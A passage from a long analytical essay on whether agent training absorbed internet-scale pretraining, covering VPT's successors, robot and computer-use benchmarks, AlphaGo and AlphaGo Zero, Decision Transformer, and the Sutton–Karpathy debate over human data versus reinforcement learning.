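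Song and colleagues then labeled the same tutorials with their own IDM and with TongUI, and used each set of labels to fine-tune UI-TARS, an open model built for computer use. The IDM's labels raised its success rate on OSWorld from 27.3% to 31.1%, while TongUI's lowered it to 23.8%. On a set of Windows tasks, the IDM's labels raised the success rate from 18.1% to 24.0%, and TongUI's lowered it to 12.9%. Since the videos were identical, the labels must account for the difference. TongUI gets its labels from UI-TARS itself, so the model was probably learning to repeat some of its own mistakes.

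FDM-1 is the closest successor to VPT in method and by far the largest. Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, announced it in February 2026. Its IDM learned from about 20 times as many hours of recordings as VPT's and labeled over 150 times as much video. Some actions, such as copying text, may only become evident later, when the text is pasted, so the IDM processes minutes of video at once. It first labels the actions it is most confident about, then uses those labels to resolve the ambiguous ones. The policy then learns to predict the next key press or mouse movement, as VPT's did, but it can take in nearly two hours of video, compared with about six seconds for VPT's.

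Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on the inferred labels with policies trained on the contractors' real actions. Those trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating interfaces and remembering symbols. They also improved on typing and verbal tasks, but more slowly than those trained on contractor data. The company blames errors in the labels. This makes sense, because a cursor that misses its target is visibly off and can be corrected with the next movement, but one wrong letter can ruin a file name or a command. The company is considering training larger models on a mixture of both kinds of data.

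That comparison favors the inferred labels partly because there are so many more of them. The curve for contractor data stops early, where training began to repeat the same recordings. Standard Intelligence also gives no score on OSWorld or any other public benchmark, so FDM-1 can't be ranked against the two tutorial-based projects. The company does show the model making a gear in the 3D-modeling program Blender and, after fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, steering a car around a San Francisco block with the arrow keys.

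### Controllers on the screen

NitroGen gets players' actions from pictures of their controllers instead of inferring them from their effects. Some players, at first mostly people who race to finish games as fast as possible, add a picture of their controller to their videos, with each button lighting up as they press it. Magne and colleagues, whose team includes several of MineDojo's makers, collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software finds the controller by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a model then reads the buttons and joysticks. Tested against real recordings, the model read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames and accounted for 84% of the variation in joystick position.

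They then hid the on-screen controller from the policy, which could otherwise have learned to read the player's actions from it. Their policy, like VPT's, did nothing too often, so they kept only segments in which the player was active at least half the time. This left 40,000 hours of video.

To test whether pretraining helped with an unfamiliar game, the researchers left one game out, fine-tuned the policy on a limited amount of play from it, and compared the result with an identical network trained from scratch on the same play. The 52% improvement was the best result, for combat in a 3D action game with 30 hours of data. It is relative, so a success rate of 40% would rise to about 61%. In the same game, navigation improved by 25% and tasks involving the game's own special mechanics by 5%. Averaged over different amounts of data, the improvement was 25% for this game and 10% for the other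 game tested, which is viewed from above and looked less like the training videos. The pretraining mostly taught skills that many games share, such as dodging and moving through a 3D space.

An outside test of NitroGen found little ability in a game it had not been fine-tuned for. Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, ran the released model on the first level of the 1996 shooter *Quake*. It did not finish the level in any of five attempts and typically reached only the first of 14 waypoints past the start. A far smaller policy, trained on 475 hours of *Quake* alone, also never finished the level, but it typically reached the fifth or sixth waypoint. The comparison is rough because NitroGen produces controller inputs, which Malyshau had to translate into keyboard and mouse actions, and the translation had no jump button. Still, the result suggests that training on a modest amount of play from the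 right game can help more than training on a huge amount from other games.

### From games to robots

Robots are the hardest case for VPT's method because people rarely post videos of themselves operating robots. Choi and colleagues tried to get around this with PC games, where players also have to look, move and handle objects. They trained InternVL3, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on text and images, on games and then fine-tuned it on robot tasks. One version learned from 259 hours of recorded play, and the other from the same recordings plus 1,055 hours of YouTube video labeled by an IDM. The table shows success rates in percent.

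| Training before the robot data | Manipulation, simulated | Navigation, simulated | Picking up a cube, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and images only | 84.8 | 75.3 | 70 |
| Plus recorded play | 96.6 | 75.3 | 80 |
| Plus recorded play and labeled YouTube video | 92.2 | 83.3 | 80 |

The recorded play helped with manipulation and the YouTube video with navigation. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation depends on precise movements, which inaccurate labels can spoil, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. Their IDM seems to have been less accurate than VPT's. It got 61% of key presses right in Minecraft, a game in its training data, compared with 90.6% for VPT's, though the two projects measured accuracy differently. The result on the real arm is weak evidence, since each version had 30 attempts and they differed by only three successes.

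In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) generate the missing robot videos from human ones. Their system takes a video of a person doing a task, redraws the arms and hands as a robot's, and uses an IDM to infer the joint movements that would produce the new video. With 50 human videos per task, success on tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot rose from 2.1% to 60.0%, averaged over two robots. Two earlier methods that calculated the robot's movements directly from the person's hand positions reached 5% to 8%. The human videos were made for the experiment and number only in the hundreds, so the results support using an IDM for robots but provide little evidence about learning from the internet at large.

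### Agents that started from text

While these projects were extending VPT's method, other researchers built agents on language models. An early example was Voyager (2023), which played Minecraft using GPT-4 with no further training. GPT-4 received a written description of the agent's surroundings and inventory, chose a task, and wrote a short program to carry it out. If the program failed, GPT-4 used the error message to try again. Voyager saved successful programs in a library for later use.

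Voyager didn't need VPT's motor skills because its programs called ready-made commands. One command could mine a block, whereas VPT's agent had to make a long run of attacks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a planner with such commands gets very different support than a policy that works a keyboard and mouse. Voyager showed that a language model already knew a great deal about what to do in Minecraft, but not that it could operate the game as a person does.

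Later game agents combined the two kinds of knowledge. Game-TARS (2025) learned from 20,000 hours of data that, according to Magne and colleagues, mixed contractors' play with examples of reasoning about images and text. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is built on the company's Gemini model. According to Malyshau, it follows goals given in words or pictures, works in 3D worlds it wasn't trained on, and improves by learning from its own play.

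On ordinary computer tasks, general models still outperformed small models trained on tutorials in 2025. In Song and colleagues' tests on OSWorld, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 43.9% of tasks without tutorials, and a system that paired o3 with a small model for locating buttons solved 50.6%. The best small model they trained on tutorials solved 31.1%. Tutorials also helped the strong models less. Tutorial examples raised Claude's score by 1.6 percentage points, while training on tutorials added 11.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL, which could barely use a computer beforehand.

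When Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, it argued that agents built on vision-language models couldn't do long tasks or process fluid video, and it presented 3D design as work that needed its own approach. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra seven months later and showed it designing a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Both companies chose their own demonstrations, but Astra's greatly weaken the claim that a general model can't do such work. An OpenAI employee then connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, which it did very well after five tries.

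Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this ability more systematically in November. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, mostly by writing and running code. It had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it wrote, much as Voyager kept its library. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details.

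The newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models made 90 attempts in total at loading a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

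### What each kind of pretraining supplies

Text describes what people want and how they get it. Minecraft's wiki lists the tools a player needs for a diamond pickaxe, and a model that has learned from such pages can work out the order without having seen anyone play. Researchers had to supply this information to agents trained on video, through VPT's reward list, Dreamer 4's instructions or Mirror's hand-written program. NitroGen, which learned only from video and actions, looks at a single frame and produces the next few controller inputs, so it can't plan far ahead or follow an instruction.

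Recorded actions contain details that people seldom write down, such as how far to move the mouse to turn around or when to let go of an object. The D2E experiments show that text and images don't fully supply these details. On the longest manipulation tasks, InternVL3 succeeded 54.2% of the time after fine-tuning on robot data alone. Training it on recorded gameplay first raised this to 93.6%, although the players weren't operating robots. Dreamer 4's comparison with Gemma 3 also supports this conclusion.

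General models showed the same division of strengths on a benchmark called RoboColiseum. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, four leading models scored far above specialized robot policies on following instructions and spatial understanding. All four did worse than one of those policies on opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one test, a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot correctly, with both hands, only after the researchers told it to hold the handles, which a person could learn by watching others cook.

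Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, reached a similar conclusion in earlier robot tests. Language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The trained controller served roughly the same purpose as Voyager's ready-made commands.

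Speed is another reason to learn from actions directly. FDM-1 works at 30 frames a second because, like VPT's policy, it acts without first reasoning in words. By contrast, a general model in one RoboColiseum experiment made about 17 planning decisions in a task that took about half an hour. Most vision-language models also need many tokens, the units in which they process input, to represent video. Standard Intelligence estimates that they use a million tokens for a minute of screen recording at full frame rate, while its own video encoder fits nearly two hours into the same number. A model that receives only occasional screenshots can fill in a form but would struggle with a fast game.

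These weaknesses may not last. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks into an index. It found no measurable progress on tasks requiring precision between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leading system's odds of success on them rose 21-fold over the next three months. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also found that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

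### What the agents of 2026 rest on

Most of the leading agents of 2026 started from pretraining on text and images. Standard Intelligence describes the usual way to build a computer-use agent as fine-tuning a vision-language model on screenshots that contractors have annotated, then using RL to teach it particular tasks. The company has no reason to exaggerate how common this method is, since it wants to replace it. Even in robotics, where one might expect action data to matter most, language models rank first and second in Playground's index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. If the leading agents were trained the way Standard Intelligence describes, they also learned from recorded actions and from RL, so their success doesn't come from text alone.

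Even VPT's successors mostly relied on pretraining that involved text. VideoAgentTrek, Watch and Learn and D2E used video to teach existing vision-language models skills they lacked. NitroGen has no language input, but its image encoder, SigLIP 2, learned from images paired with text. Only FDM-1 started without a language model and tried to make video labeled with actions the foundation of a general agent, as VPT had done for Minecraft.

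## Absorption, victory or combination: the argument tested

Most of the leading agents of 2026 were pretrained and then learned from rewards, as VPT had. At least three accounts of how pretraining and RL came together fit that outcome, so each must be defined precisely enough that evidence could contradict it.

| Reading | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | One approach makes the other's main ingredient unnecessary | Agents do much worse when either ingredient is removed |
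| Absorption | Internet-scale pretraining becomes the normal first stage of agent training, and RL remains as a later one | Leading agents start from scratch, or stop using RL |
| Combination | Developers join the two where that is convenient, and neither research program changes | Developers who used to train agents from scratch now routinely start from a pretrained model |

An experiment can test for victory by removing an ingredient, so VPT could rule out a victory on its own task. But experiments can't distinguish absorption from combination, because the joint system should beat its parts in either case. The two differ in what other developers do afterwards, so no single project could establish absorption.

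The two teams' statements from June 2022 support more than one reading. Fan and colleagues called VPT "complementary" to MineDojo, which sounds like combination. They also wrote that the success of large-scale pretraining with language had inspired a surge of interest in it among researchers who build agents, which sounds like the beginning of absorption. Baker and colleagues presented VPT as extending internet-scale pretraining to tasks that involve acting. Both teams used RL, and neither claimed to have made it obsolete.

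### The case for absorption

The argument that VPT showed agent training absorbing the language-model method has six premises:

1. RL alone failed at the diamond pickaxe.
2. Imitation alone stopped early.
3. Pretraining followed by RL succeeded.
4. The first stage was pretraining in the sense familiar from language models.
5. This sequence was new to agent training.
6. The sequence works outside Minecraft.

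VPT's single failed run is weak evidence for the first premise. But the argument requires only the narrower claim that ordinary RL makes almost no progress on a long task with a mouse and keyboard, and DreamerV3 did not refute that claim.

Some support for this comes from outside games. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, worked on Universe, a project that turned games and websites into training environments. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), he recalled trying to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks this was "way too early", because an agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward. (Linxi Fan, who later led MineDojo, co-wrote *World of Bits*, a 2017 paper on web agents, with Karpathy.) This is a recollection without measurements, but Karpathy's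 agent failed for the same reason as VPT's baseline.

Imitation has gone further since 2022 than the second premise suggests. Mirror found diamonds without any reward, though with help from a hand-written program, so imitation stopped early in VPT partly because of limits in its policy and data. RL still took VPT's agent much further than imitation had. This is enough for the argument, which requires only that RL be valuable after imitation.

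### How much of a success was it?

The sequence clearly succeeded for the diamond pickaxe, but people disagreed about how much this showed. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, claimed in an online essay that VPT played Minecraft as well as trained or expert humans. An organizer of the BASALT contest replied that this seemed "wildly false". The organizer argued that if it were true, Cannell should be almost certain that someone would win the contest's prize for human-level play that year, since entrants could build on VPT.

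Cannell looked into the contest, largely agreed, and changed his claim to one about "diamond crafting ability". He put the chance of a winner that year at about 20%, given the contest's limits on computing. He would have said 60% with far more computing and another year of research. The best entry scored far below both human players.

The organizer accepted that VPT was a clear advance, but wasn't sure that it could plan or solve puzzles rather than memorize the strategies people use most often. Cannell replied that human players also learn much of Minecraft from YouTube. That is a fair defense of learning by imitation, but it doesn't resolve the organizer's doubt. A person who has watched a tutorial can usually adapt it to a new goal, while VPT's RL-tuned agent could do little outside diamond mining.

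The third premise therefore holds if "succeeded" means that the sequence reached a goal neither stage reached alone, but not if it means that the sequence produced a generally competent player.

### Pretraining in what sense?

VPT's policy learned to predict human behavior from the web, much as a language model does. Baker and colleagues contrasted VPT with methods that learn to generate video or match it with text. They thought those methods would give an agent only a "representational" prior, meaning a good way of describing what it sees. VPT learned to act during pretraining, as a language model learns to write.

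By that distinction, MineDojo was less like language models than VPT was, because MineCLIP produced no behavior, even though MineDojo's narrated videos needed no extra labels.

A more serious difficulty is that VPT's videos covered one game, while the internet text behind a language model covers almost everything people write about. Karpathy's account of pretraining in the same interview helps explain why this breadth matters. He thinks that by predicting internet text, a model picks up knowledge and, separately, develops general procedures for learning and solving problems, such as picking up a pattern from a few examples in its input.

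VPT clearly did the first for Minecraft, but there is no sign that it did the second. Its policy had a memory of about six seconds, received no examples of new tasks and responded only weakly to captions. Baker and colleagues speculated that VPT might teach a network features useful for other purposes, such as explaining what is happening in a video, but they left this to later work.

VPT's first stage was therefore pretraining in its scale, its data source and its form of prediction, but not in how general the resulting model was. It is an open question whether more varied video would have made the model general enough. Baker and colleagues estimated that they could collect more than a million hours of video, but all of it would have been of Minecraft.

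### AlphaGo and AlphaStar did it earlier

The fifth premise is the weakest, because two of the best-known game-playing systems had already learned from human games before training with RL. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began with a network that learned to predict the moves of strong players. The network trained on about 30 million positions from games on an online server and predicted the human move 57% of the time.

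DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training changed the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$z\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $z$ was $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. This made every move $a$ in a won game more probable in its position $s$, and every move in a lost game less probable. The resulting network beat the one trained only by imitation in more than 80% of games. DeepMind also used games of self-play to train a second network that estimated who would win from a given position.

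During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by simulating moves. At each simulated position, the version DeepMind published in January 2016 chose the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, $N$ is the number of times they tried it, $c$ is a constant and $P$ is the probability a network assigned to the move in advance. Before the search has tried a move, $P$ largely determines whether it will. After 99 tries the denominator is 100, so $Q$ matters much more.

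DeepMind used the human-imitating network for $P$, even though the RL-trained network was the stronger player. The imitating network worked better in the search, probably because people consider a range of promising moves, while RL had concentrated on a single best one. VPT used a KL penalty to preserve human habits for a similar reason.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, followed in 2019. It first learned from 971,000 recorded games, which made it better than about 84% of human players before any RL. Training against other agents then made it better than 99.8% of human players. Its designers kept a penalty for deviating from the imitation policy throughout RL, whereas VPT's team gradually reduced theirs.

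Both Minecraft teams knew this history. Baker and colleagues cited the Go and StarCraft work as earlier examples of imitation from labeled games. Fan and colleagues grouped AlphaStar with VPT as pretraining for better policies. They also described two common approaches to training agents, RL from scratch and starting with human demonstrations.

A closer precedent outside games was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which OpenAI described in March 2022, three months before VPT. OpenAI started from the pretrained model, fine-tuned it on answers written by people, and then used RL with a KL penalty. VPT's best run had the same three stages, with early-game videos in place of the written answers.

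The sequence was therefore not new in 2022. VPT added a way to carry it out when nobody had logged the players' actions. This matters because most video of human activity has no such log, but it makes VPT an extension of an established method. On the question of novelty, the evidence favors combination as a description of 2022 itself. Absorption could still be right even though the sequence was not new, because a practice can become normal long after someone invents it.

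### AlphaGo Zero and the discarded human games

A more threatening precedent for absorption came in October 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero. It started from random weights and learned only by playing itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. If human data can be discarded once RL improves, VPT's videos might have been a temporary aid too.

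AlphaGo Zero could drop its human teachers because it had another one. One network produced both the move probabilities $p$ and an estimate $v$ of who would win. In each position, a search used the network to simulate many continuations, and the share of simulations that went through each move gave an improved set of probabilities, $\hat p$. Training then minimized

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat p(a)\log p(a),$$

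along with a small term that discouraged large weights. The second part is the same kind of loss as in behavioral cloning, except that the network imitated its own search instead of a person. Looking ahead usually finds a better move than a first guess does, so the search stayed a little ahead of its pupil as both improved.

DeepMind's results show clearly that human games were unnecessary in Go, but they are weaker evidence that human games were harmful, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than the version that beat Lee Sedol. DeepMind tested two changes to the network's design and found that each added around 600 points on the Elo scale that ranks players, enough to win about 97% of games against an otherwise identical opponent.

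AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version, is a closer comparison. It used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 to 11. But Master also had hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so the human games may not be why it lost.

### When an agent can do without people

Other games show how unusual Go is.

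| Task | What an untrained agent faces | Result without human data |
|---|---|---|
| Go | A win in half of its games against itself | Stronger than the versions that started from human games |
| StarCraft II | Other agents to beat, but about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step | Much weaker in DeepMind's tests |
| Minecraft, simplified controls | Rewards for early items that it can reach by chance | DreamerV3 found diamonds, in 0.4% of episodes |
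| Minecraft, mouse and keyboard | Almost no reward | VPT's baseline found occasional sticks |

A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side always wins, so even two random players produce something to learn from. A random player using a mouse and keyboard in Minecraft gets no such signal. In StarCraft, having opponents isn't enough, because an agent can learn to beat them with a few narrow strategies and never discover the rest of the game.

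Go programs also know the rules exactly, so they can search ahead without error, whereas DreamerV3 had to learn how Minecraft works as it played. For a task such as collecting diamonds, then, human data mainly shortens exploration, and anything else that shortens exploration can replace it. In DreamerV3's case, simplified controls partly replaced it.

Human data is harder to discard when it also defines the goal. In BASALT's house-building task, the agent had to match the style of a village well enough to satisfy human judges, and it couldn't find out what they liked by playing alone. An agent also can't learn that way what people mean by most of the instructions they give a computer, so it still needs human data for that part of the task.

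"Human data" also covers several kinds of data, and developers can drop one kind while keeping another. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, praised DeepSeek's work on reasoning as a case where a model's own attempts replaced examples written by experts. One of DeepSeek's models learned to reason by RL without such examples, but it started from a network pretrained on a vast amount of text.

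Their other main example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through RL. Most of the proofs came from RL, but RL built on what the program had learned from the human ones. Both examples fit absorption better than they fit a victory for RL.

### Could supervised learning replace RL?

A victory might also have gone the other way, to prediction. Decision Transformer, which researchers at Berkeley, Facebook and Google introduced in 2021, treated a control task as a sequence to complete. Its training data consisted of recorded episodes in the form

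$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1, \hat R_2, s_2, a_2, \dots \qquad \text{with} \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} r_k,$$

where $\hat R_t$ is the total reward still to come. The network learned to predict each action from what preceded it, as a language model predicts a word. To get good play, the user started the sequence with a high number for $\hat R_1$, and the network predicted what an agent that earned so much would do. STEVE-1 used a similar idea, with the embedding of a later video clip in place of the score.

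If $\pi_0$ describes the recorded behavior, a perfect network of this kind would choose actions with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\,p(R \mid s, a)}{p(R \mid s)}.$$

Suppose half of the recorded players dig carefully and always earn 5 points, while the other half dig recklessly and earn 10 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Everyone who earned 10 was reckless, so a network asked for 10 points always digs recklessly and earns 1 point on average instead of 5. Asking for a high score selects lucky actions along with good ones, which is a problem in a game where diamonds lie in random places. RL avoids this mistake because it compares average results. Asking for a high score also requires recordings that contain high scores.

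DeepMind's Gato, from May 2022, covered a much wider range of tasks. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting, and stacking blocks with a robot arm. All of its training was supervised. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half of an expert's score.

Most of the control data behind Gato's apparent victory for prediction came from agents that DeepMind had trained with RL. Gato showed that one network could copy many specialists, but not that those specialists could be produced without RL. VPT's first stage learned from human examples instead, but VPT then needed RL to get to a diamond.

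Some observers expected this line of work to lead quickly to general agents. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written the same month, Branwen said the obvious thing to do was to apply one model to everything, in the manner of Decision Transformer, and thought Gato was the only serious attempt so far. He expected a larger successor to handle robots, code, web forms and games, but acknowledged that there might still be nothing in two years.

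No such successor appeared in that time. Branwen later added in a note that ChatGPT's success had led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and concentrate on the language model Gemini, which ended the Gato research. He thought similar approaches had only recently begun to return, possibly in Google's work on robots. The idea that a large enough Gato could replace RL therefore went largely untested, and the developers of the leading models kept RL as a later stage of training.

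### Priors from language

In *The Second Half*, a 2025 essay on where AI research should go next, Shunyu Yao wrote that RL finally works and generalizes. Yao divides RL into three parts: the algorithm, the environment and the agent's prior knowledge. In Yao's account, researchers concentrated on algorithms for years. OpenAI then turned to environments, beginning with Gym, a standard collection of games and control problems, and continuing with World of Bits and Universe. The idea was that if the whole digital world became a set of environments, a clever enough algorithm might learn to do anything in it. Prior knowledge came last, and pretraining on language supplied it.

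Baker and colleagues had run a small controlled test of this idea three years earlier in VPT. They changed the network's initial weights while keeping the algorithm, the game and the reward almost the same. The agent scored higher when it started from a better prior, which is unusually clear evidence of a prior's value.

Karpathy came to the same view from his experience with Universe. He told Patel that developers now train computer-using agents on top of a large language model, and that "you have to get the language model first". He also called the field's years of RL in games "a misstep", because he had never seen how games would lead to an agent that could do, say, an accountant's work.

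This strongly supports the sixth premise if the premise refers only to the order of the stages. But it also shows that the field didn't generalize from VPT. The prior that spread was a language model, which people could instruct and apply to many tasks. VPT's direct successors applied its pseudo-labeling to computers and robots but reported no RL stage. The full sequence reached other domains mostly through language models, which were already being trained with it before VPT appeared.

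Arguments for giving agents prior knowledge also predated both. The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* argued that "pure" RL, in which an agent learns each task from nothing, was limited, and surveyed ways to build in knowledge and instructions. Practice since then fits absorption better than combination, because people who once trained agents from scratch, such as Karpathy, came to treat a pretrained model as the starting point.

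### The dissent

Some of the people who did most to develop RL see the same history as a detour. Richard Sutton, a co-author of *Reward is enough*, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on RL. In 2025 he and David Silver described three eras of AI. In the era of simulation, RL agents mastered games such as Go and StarCraft but couldn't cope with open-ended problems. In the era of human data, AI systems could handle a wider range of tasks, but developers largely discarded learning from experience. Silver and Sutton expected an era of experience to follow, in which agents would learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

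They agreed with VPT's team that strong human priors had reduced the need for exploration, but they regarded this as a loss as well as a gain. They argued that an agent learning from human judgment can't discover ideas that people fail to appreciate. A model trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have corrected this only by testing its beliefs against the world.

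That argument applies well to an agent trained only to imitate, or rewarded only by human opinion, but less well to one that begins with imitation and then learns from real outcomes. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that a person would choose about once in 10,000 times, according to its own network. Commentators at first took it for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo had started by learning from human games, and it still found a move that people had overlooked.

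VPT never produced anything so original, but its reward also came from the state of the game, and the fading KL penalty let it drop human habits that reduced its reward.

Sutton went further in September 2025, when Patel put a close version of the case for absorption to him in the interview *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so that it gets some answers right, and that training on experience can build on these. Sutton rejected this, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, and that a language model has no goal that would make one response right and another wrong.

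He then added that RL does have such a standard, because the right action is the one that brings reward. People can therefore give an RL agent prior knowledge, and the agent can check it. VPT included this check. Sutton would say that its imitation stage had no goal, but its second stage tested the copied behavior against a reward and changed what didn't earn it. His philosophical objection is to imitation as a complete account of intelligence, so it doesn't apply to an agent that goes on to RL.

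Sutton's historical objection is that starting with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad" in practice, though he admitted that there is no reason in principle why it has to be. He suggested that researchers become attached to the human knowledge and are overtaken by methods that scale better. He gave AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, as an example of a program that improved by dropping human knowledge.

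A week later, Patel (2025) answered in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it had learned from human games, so human data need not do harm. StarCraft and Minecraft are further problems for Sutton's generalization. Human data made AlphaStar much stronger, and in Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, the agent without human data made no progress. The generalization describes Go and chess well, but both games have exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and they take little compute to simulate.

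The two men also disagreed about whether people learn by imitation. Patel gave the example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that nobody could work them out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the example but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error, which people share with other animals. He thought that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to human intelligence. Karpathy answered that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already built much of what it needs. He called pretraining a "crappy" version of evolution that developers can carry out.

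Neither analogy settles which method will work better for machines, but the two leading dissenters are now trying to find out. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually from their own experience "rather than from us", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Silver has left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first round of funding. Success at another board game would be little evidence for RL, since AlphaGo Zero already showed that it can do without human data there. For RL to win the argument, an agent would have to start without human data and match a pretrained one at open-ended work, such as using a computer to do what somebody asks.
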